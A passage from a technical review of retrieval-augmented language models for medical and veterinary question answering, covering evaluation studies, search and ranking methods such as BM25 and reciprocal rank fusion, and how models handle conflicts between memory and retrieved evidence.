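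"Accuracy" here means that software rated the answer's wording as similar enough to a reference answer. This is a poor test for medicine, since a misplaced decimal point in a dose barely changes the wording. It can also fail good answers. Of the 16 recurring errors the team examined, three were correct answers in different words, eight were omissions, three were hallucinations and two were reasoning that missed the point of the question. The paper attributes the hallucinations to poor web results, which is odd because it describes the version it examined as having no web search.

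The assistant uses decision trees to ask follow-up questions. If a farmer writes only that a lamb has diarrhoea, it asks how severe the diarrhoea is, how long it has lasted and what other signs there are. On questions drawn from the trees, accuracy rose from almost zero to 87% after the team added the trees to the corpus as questions and answers. But the test questions appear to be the same ones added to the corpus, so the system may have just looked up the answers. On the specialists' questions, adding the trees to plain retrieval gained less than three percentage points.

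Other livestock projects also use retrieval, though mostly for husbandry or paperwork rather than treatment:

- Leite, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Environmental Control in Broiler Production*, studied its effect on advice about the climate in chicken houses.
- *A LLM-Powered Agent for Summarizing Critical Information* describes an assistant for certifying pig farms on the same Brazilian platform.
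- *Evaluating Small Language Models for Agentic On-Farm Decision Support Systems* (2025) set small models questions that they could answer from dairy science papers, the web or a farm's own database. One question asked how to hide disease from inspectors.
- ExtensionBot, which *The evolution of large language models and their impact on animal sciences* describes, draws on more than 360,000 publications from US agricultural advisory services and cites its sources.

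### Records and exams, without retrieval

Studies of veterinary records have mostly tested how well models read text they are given, without retrieval. Wulcan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extracts from 250 cats' records at a teaching hospital and asked whether each extract mentioned each of six signs of chronic bowel disease, for a total of 1,500 questions. The model disagreed with the majority of five human readers on 43 questions (2.9%), and in 35 of these it reported a sign that the majority did not. Many of the 43 disagreements were close calls, since at least one reader agreed with the model in 35 of them. Others were clear mistakes, such as counting a spat-out pill as vomiting.

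The model also had to quote the text behind each answer, and it invented no quotations. It did shorten "occasionally strains in litter box to defecate, no diarrhea" to "occasional diarrhea", which reverses the meaning, although it still answered the question about diarrhoea correctly. These are good results, but the model received each extract whole, and the longest was only 1,262 words. An assistant that must first search years of notes could also fail to find the right entry.

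Poore, Pinard and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters*, compared three commercial tools that summarise veterinary cancer records, again without testing retrieval. A language model scored the summaries out of five. Hachiko got a median of 4.61, and the other two products, which the abstract doesn't name, got 2.55 and 2.45. The scores hardly changed when the team repeated the grading, but this doesn't show that they were accurate.

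Exam studies provide little evidence about retrieval either. *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations* compared nine chatbots on a final exam in Hong Kong, but did not also test each one with the ability to search a fixed corpus. Agreement with the correct answers was lowest in dentistry, behaviour, anaesthesia and pain management, diagnostic imaging and soft tissue surgery.

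### Vendors' claims

Companies report higher figures for their own tools than most of these studies do. OpenVet, whose assistant gives source references, announced that its system had achieved a perfect score on the NAVLE, the licensing exam for vets in the US and Canada (dvm360, 2025). In a later press release, the company described how it evaluates clinical accuracy and gave the results of its benchmark of foundational knowledge (OpenVet, 2026).

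Vet-AI, which makes an app that advises pet owners, claims 81% accuracy on 48 simulated enquiries. VetSurgeon's *Vet-AI says its veterinary triage tool outperforms Gemini and ChatGPT* reports that three British vets judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. Blinding is a good sign, but 48 invented enquiries is a small test, and the company announced the result itself. Neither company's figure shows how much retrieval contributed.

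Buyers usually have even less evidence to judge a tool by. In the US and Canada, veterinary AI tools need no federal approval before sale. Brundage (2026), in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, checked the public documents for 71 products, 47 of which generate text or take notes during consultations. Only one of those 47 had published validation evidence. The audit covered only public documents, so some companies may have evidence that they share on request.

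## How passages are found and where evidence is lost before the answer

Search failures caused most of the wrong answers in the Brazilian poultry test and in Vach and colleagues' test on German stroke and carotid guidelines. In those cases, a better language model would have received the same passages. Some of the German searches mixed up stenting with surgery to clear the carotid artery. Others missed answers that were in tables that had become unreadable or were scattered across several parts of a guideline.

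### Splitting documents

A passage must be short enough to compare closely with a question and to fit in the model's input alongside others. Vollmer and colleagues cut their guideline into passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each sharing 64 tokens with the next. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used 512 tokens with an overlap of 50. The overlap can help keep sentences near a cut with the text they depend on. On the FDA's page about meloxicam, it would probably keep the words "in the United States" in the same passage as the sentence that depends on them.

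Tables are harder to split. A guideline table may hold a dozen recommendations, so a passage containing the whole table matches many questions weakly. A single row matches one question well but can lose the heading that shows which patients it covers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* compared the two approaches. The team copied the tables of four European heart guidelines into structured records by hand, then built one index of whole tables and another with one recommendation and its grade per passage. They used the search to check claims a model had already written, rather than to write answers.

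With either index, the checker caught 42 of 59 confirmed errors. It caught 47 when the team also restricted each search to the right guideline and section, so finer splitting helped only when the software had the source of each piece. This restriction was easier to apply in the test than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers had written every question from a known section and could limit the search to it.

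Labels on passages can also limit which ones are searched. In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026), the software searched each patient's notes separately, which keeps one patient's results out of another's answer. A veterinary system could label passages by species and leave dog doses out of a search about a cat.

### Matching by words and by meaning

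The standard method for matching by words is BM25, short for "Best Matching 25". As *MRAG* (2026) explains, its score depends on how often the question's words appear in a passage, how rare those words are in the corpus, and how long the passage is. The usual formula adds up one term for each word in the question:

score = sum of: rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / average L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length, and k and b are settings. With k at 1.2 and a passage of average length, the part after "rarity" equals 1 for one appearance, 1.38 for two and 1.96 for ten, and it never reaches 2.2, so repeating a word can raise a passage's score only so far. In a general veterinary corpus, "meloxicam" is rare and adds much more to the score than "cat", which adds little.

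BM25 works well for drug names, gene names and abbreviations, which have to match exactly. It fails when the question and the document use different words for the same thing, such as "kidney disease" and "renal impairment".

Matching by meaning is meant to solve this problem. A neural network converts the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings. Bal and Puhan's embeddings had 1,536 numbers each. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software usually compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which treats them as vectors and measures how closely their directions match. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction. Because the software can compute the passages' embeddings in advance, it can search a large corpus quickly.

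Embedding search can retrieve a passage that is close in topic but does not contain the answer, for instance because it concerns the wrong species.

Tests of the two methods have not shown a clear winner. Vach and colleagues had a language model write 384 questions, each from one passage of the German guidelines, and checked whether the search returned that passage in its top five results. BM25 returned it for 82.0% of the questions, and four embedding models did so for 34.1% to 78.4%. BM25's lead over the best two embedding models was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The test probably also favoured BM25, since a model that writes a question from a passage will tend to reuse the passage's words. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* also found that BM25 did better on patients' notes.

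BM25 and embeddings often find different documents, which is the main reason to use both. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) tested them on 3,986 questions from BioASQ, a long-running biomedical question-answering challenge. BM25 alone found 80.6% of the relevant documents in its top 200 results, embeddings alone found about 83%, and the two together found 99.3%. Roughly two-thirds of the questions depended on exact terms, and the rest needed a match between different wordings.

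But a model rarely gets 200 documents. In the same test, the top 10 from the combined search included only 68.7% of the relevant ones. Bal and Puhan gave their model 10 passages per question and found almost no benefit from adding BM25 to embedding search. Combining the methods gets the evidence onto a long list of candidates, but the system still has to rank it near the top.

### Merging the rankings

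BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them together makes little sense. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed a simple solution that is still in wide use. It ignores the scores and uses only each passage's rank in each list:

score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank)

| Passage | Rank by words | Rank by meaning | Score |
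|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1/64 + 1/64 = 0.0313 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 1/120 + 1/120 = 0.0167 |
| D | 1 | not found | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

Passage A scores slightly higher than passage B, although B came first in one list. Without the constant 60, B would score 1.1 and A only 0.5. The constant limits how much one method can lift a passage that the other ranks low. Cormack and colleagues picked 60 in a pilot test and found that any value from 10 to 100 gave nearly the same results.

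The last two rows show a drawback when there are only two lists. A passage ranked 60th in both scores higher than one ranked first in one list and missing from the other, even though the second search is meant to find what the first one misses.

Developers can give the two parts different weights. The team that searched patients' notes multiplied the BM25 part by 0.7 and the embedding part by 0.3. With those weights, B scores 0.0158 and A scores 0.0156, so B ranks higher.

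### Reranking

Many systems then run a slower, more thorough model, called a reranker or cross-encoder, on the candidates. An embedding model converts the question and the passage into vectors separately, whereas a reranker scores them together. It can therefore detect when a passage about the right drug concerns the wrong species. This scoring can't be done before the question arrives, so systems rerank only a shortlist. Vollmer and colleagues reranked 20 passages and kept five.

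Bal and Puhan compared five search methods on 250 BioASQ questions, with GPT-4o-mini both writing the answers and judging them. Compared with embeddings alone, reranking raised the score for passage relevance from 0.809 to 0.852 and lowered the score for finding all the necessary information from 0.887 to 0.852, but both changes are within the margin of error. Another method had the model rephrase each question in three ways and searched with all three versions. This mostly brought in irrelevant passages, and the relevance score fell to 0.671, although rephrasing should help with abbreviations such as "MI" (myocardial infarction or mitral insufficiency).

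Despite these differences, the judge's score for whether answers stuck to their passages stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 for every method, since an answer can stick closely to the wrong passages. GPT-4o-mini scored higher, at 0.978, when it got no passages, because it had nothing to contradict.

### Measuring what a search finds

Kim and colleagues measured searches against their must-have statements, the individual facts that an adequate answer has to include. For the cat on meloxicam, suppose there are four:

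1. Feline guidelines allow cautious use in cats with stable kidney disease.
2. The daily dose is 0.01 to 0.05 mg/kg, and the vet should use the lowest that works.
3. The cat needs laboratory tests at least every six months.
4. The European label rules out use in cats with impaired kidney function.

Suppose also that the search returns these five invented passages:

| Rank | Passage | Must-have statements it supports |
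|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meloxicam doses for dogs | None |
| 2 | Feline guidelines on doses | 2 |
| 3 | Diets for cats with kidney disease | None |
| 4 | A review article that repeats the guideline dose | 2 |
| 5 | Feline guidelines on monitoring | 3 |

Precision@k is the share of the top k passages that support at least one must-have statement. Precision@5 is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Coverage@k is the share of must-have statements that the top k passages together support. Coverage@5 is 2 out of 4, or 50%, because the passage at rank 4 only repeats evidence from the passage at rank 2.

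Miss@k is the share of questions for which none of the top k passages is relevant. The cat question is a miss at k = 1 but not at k = 5. If a test had two questions, the cat question and one whose top five passages were all irrelevant, Miss@5 would be 50%.

These scores weight all facts equally. In this example, the search missed the two facts that determine whether the cat should have the drug at all.

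### The Yale-led audit

Kim and colleagues, a Yale-led team, used these measures in the most detailed expert study of medical retrieval so far. They took 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

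The team based their design on a survey of 35 published studies, to test retrieval as medical researchers commonly build it. The retriever, MedCPT, matches by meaning and was trained on searches of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The corpus combined 23.9 million PubMed articles with textbooks, clinical guidelines, a clinical reference work and Wikipedia. The model received the top 16 passages.

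The clinicians who built the patient question set supplied its must-have statements. GPT-4o picked those for the exam questions from explanations written by experts. A medical student checked 293 of its choices and agreed with 81%.

Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages at least partly supported a must-have statement. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. By contrast, Vollmer and colleagues' search found 92% of the reference sections, but they searched only one guideline.

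The search covered 27.8% of the essential facts for exam questions and 53.6% for patient questions. An exam case typically describes a patient without naming the disease, but the useful evidence may be about the disease. A retriever that looks for text resembling the question can easily miss that evidence.

More evidence was lost when the models selected passages to cite. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited and 43.0% of those that Llama cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it had received, and Llama about a quarter. The passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the must-have statements. These figures don't measure whether the cited passages support the sentences that cite them, because a passage that the experts marked as irrelevant may still support a sentence that makes an optional point.

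Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of answers that included every must-have statement fell by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama.

GPT-4o's fall was 12 answers out of 200, which could be partly chance, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual. The team didn't tell the experts which answers had used retrieval, and removed the reference lists before the experts scored the answers. If some experts recognised the retrieval answers anyway, as the raters of the oral cancer answers did, any expectation that retrieval helps would have made the fall look smaller. The audit is weak evidence that retrieval makes answers less factual, but good evidence that a standard setup can fail to help.

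### Facts that disappeared

Kim and colleagues sorted the must-have statements by what had happened to the supporting evidence. They then compared how fully each model covered those statements when answering with retrieval and from memory. A partly covered statement counted as half.

| What happened to the evidence | GPT-4o, from memory | GPT-4o, with retrieval | Llama, from memory | Llama, with retrieval |
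|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Llama's answers covered 46.7% of the facts that the search missed when it worked without passages, but only 39.4% when it was given 16 passages that didn't mention them. This is probably because a model builds its answer around the passages in its input and tends to leave out whatever they lack. In the meloxicam example, a model given the five passages might write only about doses and monitoring, even if it could have stated without them that the European label excludes cats with kidney disease.

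The first two rows of the table are harder to interpret. An answer that includes a fact is more likely to cite a passage about it, so the gain in the top row doesn't show that citing a passage makes the answer more complete. The bottom row avoids this problem because the search ended before the model began writing.

Statements that cited irrelevant passages were less often factual, especially those from Llama, the smaller model. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of that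 material in its answer. These cases fit experiments in which irrelevant text distracted models.

### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both problems. To find more evidence, they had the model answer the question from memory and used that draft, including its reasoning, as the search query. A draft usually names a likely disease, which gives the retriever something better to match. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' judgements of 3,200 question-passage pairs. This filter checked the top 256 passages and kept at most 32. If it kept none, the model answered without retrieved passages.

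They tested the repaired system on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and 1,278 published cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenges, each with four possible answers. None of these questions had been used to design the system. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models.

| Model | Benchmarks: no retrieval | Benchmarks: standard | Benchmarks: repaired | JAMA: no retrieval | JAMA: standard | JAMA: repaired |
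|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

The repaired system did better than standard retrieval for all nine models. It also did better than no retrieval for seven of them, with the largest gain for the weakest model, but brought no gain for the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. On the JAMA cases, standard retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 points, and the repaired system recovered 4.0 of those points.

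According to Kim and colleagues, passages add little to what a strong model knows but can still mislead it. That explanation would also fit the endocarditis results. If it is right, standard retrieval will hurt more models on questions like these as models improve.

Filtering and query rewriting both helped, but rewriting helped more. On the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.9 points over no retrieval with filtering alone, 4.8 with rewriting alone and 6.6 with both. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4 points with rewriting alone and 2.6 with both.

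Rewriting can also misdirect the search if the draft is wrong. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. The draft favoured parvovirus B19, so the search targeted parvovirus and found nothing on ehrlichiosis. A clinician reading such an answer will see a wrong diagnosis with real references.

Experts also checked the evidence retrieved for Llama-3.1-8B in 27 of the JAMA cases. Precision@8 rose from 41.7% with standard retrieval to 53.7% with the repaired system, and Coverage@8 rose from 33.6% to 41.1%. But the repaired system still missed most of the essential facts, the number of cases with no relevant passage went from five to six, and 36.3% of the passages it cited were irrelevant. Because the model was picking more correct options, a developer who tracked only accuracy would think the evidence was much better than it was.

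The team also gave the models notes from 2,019 dermatology consultations at Yale's hospitals, with the diagnosis removed. Compared with no retrieval, standard retrieval raised the share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B's first suggestion matched a recorded diagnosis by 8.2 percentage points, and the repaired system raised it by 10.5. In a blinded review of 40 of these cases, dermatologists found that the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases in each of the three conditions.

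### When the model doesn't know the answer

Strong models may still need retrieval. Kim and colleagues argue that benchmarks rarely test the information that most justifies it, such as newly updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's record. Their argument is fairly convincing, but their experiments didn't test any of these uses.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, wrote 639 questions from published reports of rare cases that standard guidelines don't cover. They changed details such as the patient's age so that the questions no longer matched the reports exactly, and physicians checked every question. The retrieval corpus held 53,617 case reports. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and up to about 82% with retrieval.

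GPT-5.2 gained about 26 points from retrieval on rare cases, while the newer GPT-5.4 lost 5 on the JAMA cases. The most likely reason is that the case-report corpus contained specific information GPT-5.2 had not learned. The corpus also contained the source report for every question, a big advantage that a doctor with a rare patient may not have. An answer counted as correct only if its main recommendation matched the report, so a different but reasonable treatment would have counted as wrong.

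Most of the 15 retrievers that Lee and colleagues tried ranked the right report first less than half the time, even though the corpus always contained the answer. Models also made many errors when the team gave them the right report. In the strongest models, more than 40% of those errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question, such as adding treatments to the one that the report described.

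Kim and colleagues recommend running a matched comparison for each system, on data like those it will handle in use, and repeating it whenever the model, retriever or corpus changes. The repeat is easy to neglect when a hospital upgrades its model, but it matters because a search that helped the old model could make the new one worse.

### Choosing the corpus

Developers can also improve a search by changing what it covers. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested restricting searches to approved websites, using 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half the questions asked for facts and half described a patient.

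Three models from the search company Perplexity answered every question four times with the whole web available, then four times with the search limited to the websites of the academy and its journals. The team also put the questions to OpenEvidence, a commercial assistant for health professionals that searches medical literature. Two neurologists scored the answers without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

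| System | Correct answers, open web | Correct answers, approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| OpenEvidence (own index) | not applicable | 82.5% |

The basic model gained most from the approved list. Its answers had half the odds of a better rating when they cited at least one non-professional source, such as a news site or blog. For the most advanced model, source type had no clear link to accuracy, perhaps because that model was better at ignoring poor sources. For the two stronger models, the approved list mainly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones and barely changed the share that were plainly wrong.

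These gains probably overstate the benefit of restricting the search to approved sites. The questions came from guidelines by the same organisation as those sites, so the restriction directed the search towards the source of the correct answers. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that OpenEvidence did about as well without the restriction, which suggests that good sources matter more than the particular site. That is plausible, but OpenEvidence differs from Perplexity in many other ways. They propose a better test, which would keep the American questions but restrict the search to European neurology guidelines.

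Restricting the search to a few good sources can lower accuracy. When Kim and colleagues varied the corpus in their repaired system, only the full mixture improved results for every type of question. Accuracy on the JAMA cases fell when the system searched only textbooks, guidelines and a clinical reference work, and also when it searched only Wikipedia. The neurology list worked because the approved sites covered the questions. A list that is too short for the questions will exclude relevant evidence as well as blogs.

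Approved sources can also disagree. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) answered real questions from transplant patients using handbooks from several institutions. The answer could change with the handbook, and with better retrieval they found far more disagreement than earlier estimates had suggested. The cat's vet would have the same problem, because any sensible developer would approve both the European label and the feline guidelines.

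## When the model's memory and the retrieved passage disagree

A model can still answer incorrectly after a successful search, because the retrieved passage may contradict its memory. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and it can lead to two opposite errors. The model can rely on a wrong memory despite a correct passage, for example by recommending a treatment that the newest guideline has dropped. It can also override a correct memory with an error from the passage, such as a misprinted dose.

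### Two error rates

The wrong-memory rate is the share of questions that the model answers from memory, among those where its memory is wrong and the passage is right. The wrong-passage rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the passage's answer, among those where the passage is wrong and the model's memory is right.

Suppose a model's memory and the retrieved passage disagree on ten questions about doses. The passage is right on six and the memory on four. A developer tries three prompts:

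| Instruction to the model | Wrong memory kept | Wrong passage followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 |
| "Answer only from the passage" | 0 of 6 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 6 |
| "Use your own judgement" | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 5 |

The strict instruction removes the first error, but the model now repeats every wrong passage, and the number of correct answers doesn't change. The instruction makes the model follow passages more often without helping it tell which ones are wrong. A developer who tested only with correct passages would think the instruction had solved the problem.

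The best instruction also depends on how accurate the corpus is. If the passage were right on nine of the ten questions, the strict instruction would give nine correct answers.

### The standard experiment

Most studies of knowledge conflicts follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a question without documents, to find out what its memory holds.
2. Take a passage that contains the correct answer and change the value in it.
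3. Ask again with the edited passage in the input.
4. Record whether the model gives the value from its memory, the value from the passage, or neither.

Researchers use similar edits to test whether a model really used the source it cites.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions on six subjects. Of these, 249 were about drug doses from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, and the team multiplied each dose by ten different factors from 0.1 to 10. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the site gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page and 30 mg with the correct page. When the page was edited to say 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. But it accepted 45 mg, which is only 1.5 times the correct dose.

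Across all six subjects, when the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, both models stuck with their memory only about 4% of the time. These models are long out of date, but several newer tests have found the same imbalance between the two errors.

### Newer medical tests

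In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) collected 1,840 documents on 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Half of the documents supported the correct answer and half the wrong one. The models had to answer yes or no.

| Model | No document | Correct document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% |
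| Meditron3-8B (medical version of Llama-3.1-8B) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini scored 38 percentage points lower when given a wrong document. But the models were instructed to answer from the document, so some of these errors came from following that instruction. The scores without a document are also less impressive than they look, because always answering "no" would have scored 73.5%.

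In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in 203 questions about clinical trial results, and in the corresponding trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small reasoning models, whether the "treatment" had worked.

No model refused, and most answers followed the altered trials without noting a problem. Models that reason before answering did little better. In some of the written reasoning, a model explained the problem away, for example by suggesting that a "SIM card" might be a flat, absorbable material. For toxic substances, up to 80% of outputs contained no sign of hesitation.

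A model asked a question that begins "Given these studies" may reasonably summarize them, and its summary can be accurate even when a trial is absurd. The models' more serious failure was giving no warning. A patient who reads that a toxic dose of cocaine improved survival needs to be told that the source can't be right.

### Confidence in memory

In *ClashEval*, models followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their memory. Wu, Wu and Zou measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer when it had no passage. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

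This effect is weaker in current models, at least when they see the passage before they answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models by giving them a single false sentence and a question, mostly about who directed or wrote something. It measured how well known each subject was by visits to its Wikipedia page. In a second version, the model first answered from memory, then received the false sentence as a new source that disagreed with its answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

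| Model | Sentence first, obscure subject | Sentence first, well-known subject | After own answer, obscure subject | After own answer, well-known subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

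These rates include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so they aren't strictly wrong-passage rates. GPT-5.5 answered only 62% correctly without the sentence. But the order has a large effect on four of the five models. If this carries over to medicine, an assistant that answers from memory and searches only when the user objects will be more likely to stick to an outdated answer than one that searches first.

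### Implausible passages

Models also follow a passage less often when its content is hard to believe. In *ClashEval*, they were less likely to adopt an edited value the further it was from their own answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found the same in *Task Matters* when they told a later model, GPT-5.2, to ignore the passage and answer from memory. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted that memory with an implausible claim, and 33.7% when the contradicting claim was plausible.

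This is hard to reconcile with models accepting toasters and poisons as treatments. They probably did so because the descriptions of the absurd trials were long and consistent. *ClashEval* changed one value in an otherwise normal page, whereas Mo and colleagues changed every mention of the treatment, so nothing else in the text contradicted the replacement.

A test on 31 open models supports this explanation. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models one false sentence about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Every model became more likely to repeat the falsehood when they replaced the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. A model may therefore catch a misprint in a dose table more easily than a fraudulent paper, and the paper will usually do more harm.

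### Replaced guidelines

A guideline that stood for ten years appears far more often in the training text than the one that replaced it last spring. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. From memory, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Llama-3.1-8B chose the outdated one 25% of the time.

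Accuracy fell steadily the later the newest guideline's year, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this was because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. Search tools did not reliably help. One raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, but another lowered it by 3.2.

It is less clear that frequently repeated facts are also harder for a passage to override. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models more often kept the capital they remembered when the country was frequently mentioned, but the pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent from two of the largest, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Those two may have seen so much text that even rarely mentioned capitals are firmly stored. The frequency measure may also poorly reflect their training data, which is not public.

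How often a fact changes may matter more than how often it appears. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match a supplied passage when the facts change over time or are disputed. If the same is true in medicine, retrieved evidence would be least effective at correcting answers about the facts that most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but he used stable facts, such as the director of a film, and measured change by edits to a database entry.

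Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on guidelines in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They extracted 1,709 changed recommendations from successive versions of real guidelines and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with text from the new guideline. An automated judge checked whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included the whole change.

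| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The strongest model almost always detected that the advice had changed, but more than a fifth of its answers left out or distorted part of the new advice. Two clinicians checked 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. The other 83 were compatible with the new guideline.

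Qwen3-4B's errors more often came from losing a qualifier, such as which patients the advice covers, or getting the strength of the recommendation wrong than from repeating old advice. Only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content, and some of that may have come from the old recommendation in the input rather than from memory. Outdated content was most common when a guideline had adjusted existing advice. It appeared in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was new. Readers can also easily miss a subtle revision, because most of the old answer is still right.

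### Instructions to rely on the documents

Instructions can greatly change how often models adopt a false answer from a document. Jeripity Venkata repeated his test on 100 questions with two prompts. When he told the models to answer only from the document, all five adopted the false answer every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted it in 6% of cases, Claude in 8%, Gemini in 12%, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%.

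This is the same trade-off as in the ten-question example, but in real models. "Answer only from the documents" is a common instruction in clinical systems because it keeps a model from relying on outdated knowledge. It also removes most of the model's resistance to misprints in those documents.

Even strict instructions don't always work. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, but its accuracy was still about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its memory in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with it. The model also made the opposite error, following passages when told to ignore them. They also found that restating the passage helped on tasks that depend on the passage but hurt on tasks that depend on memory.

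Asking models to be sceptical had little effect in the trials with absurd treatments. In every model, it raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points relative to the same questions with real treatments. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new guideline, the share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that included the whole guideline change stayed almost the same.

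An instruction may not work equally well for every question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the wording of a question could change how often a model relied on its memory by up to 95 percentage points. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question about a capital with a sentence to complete that began "Of course" had this effect.

### Training

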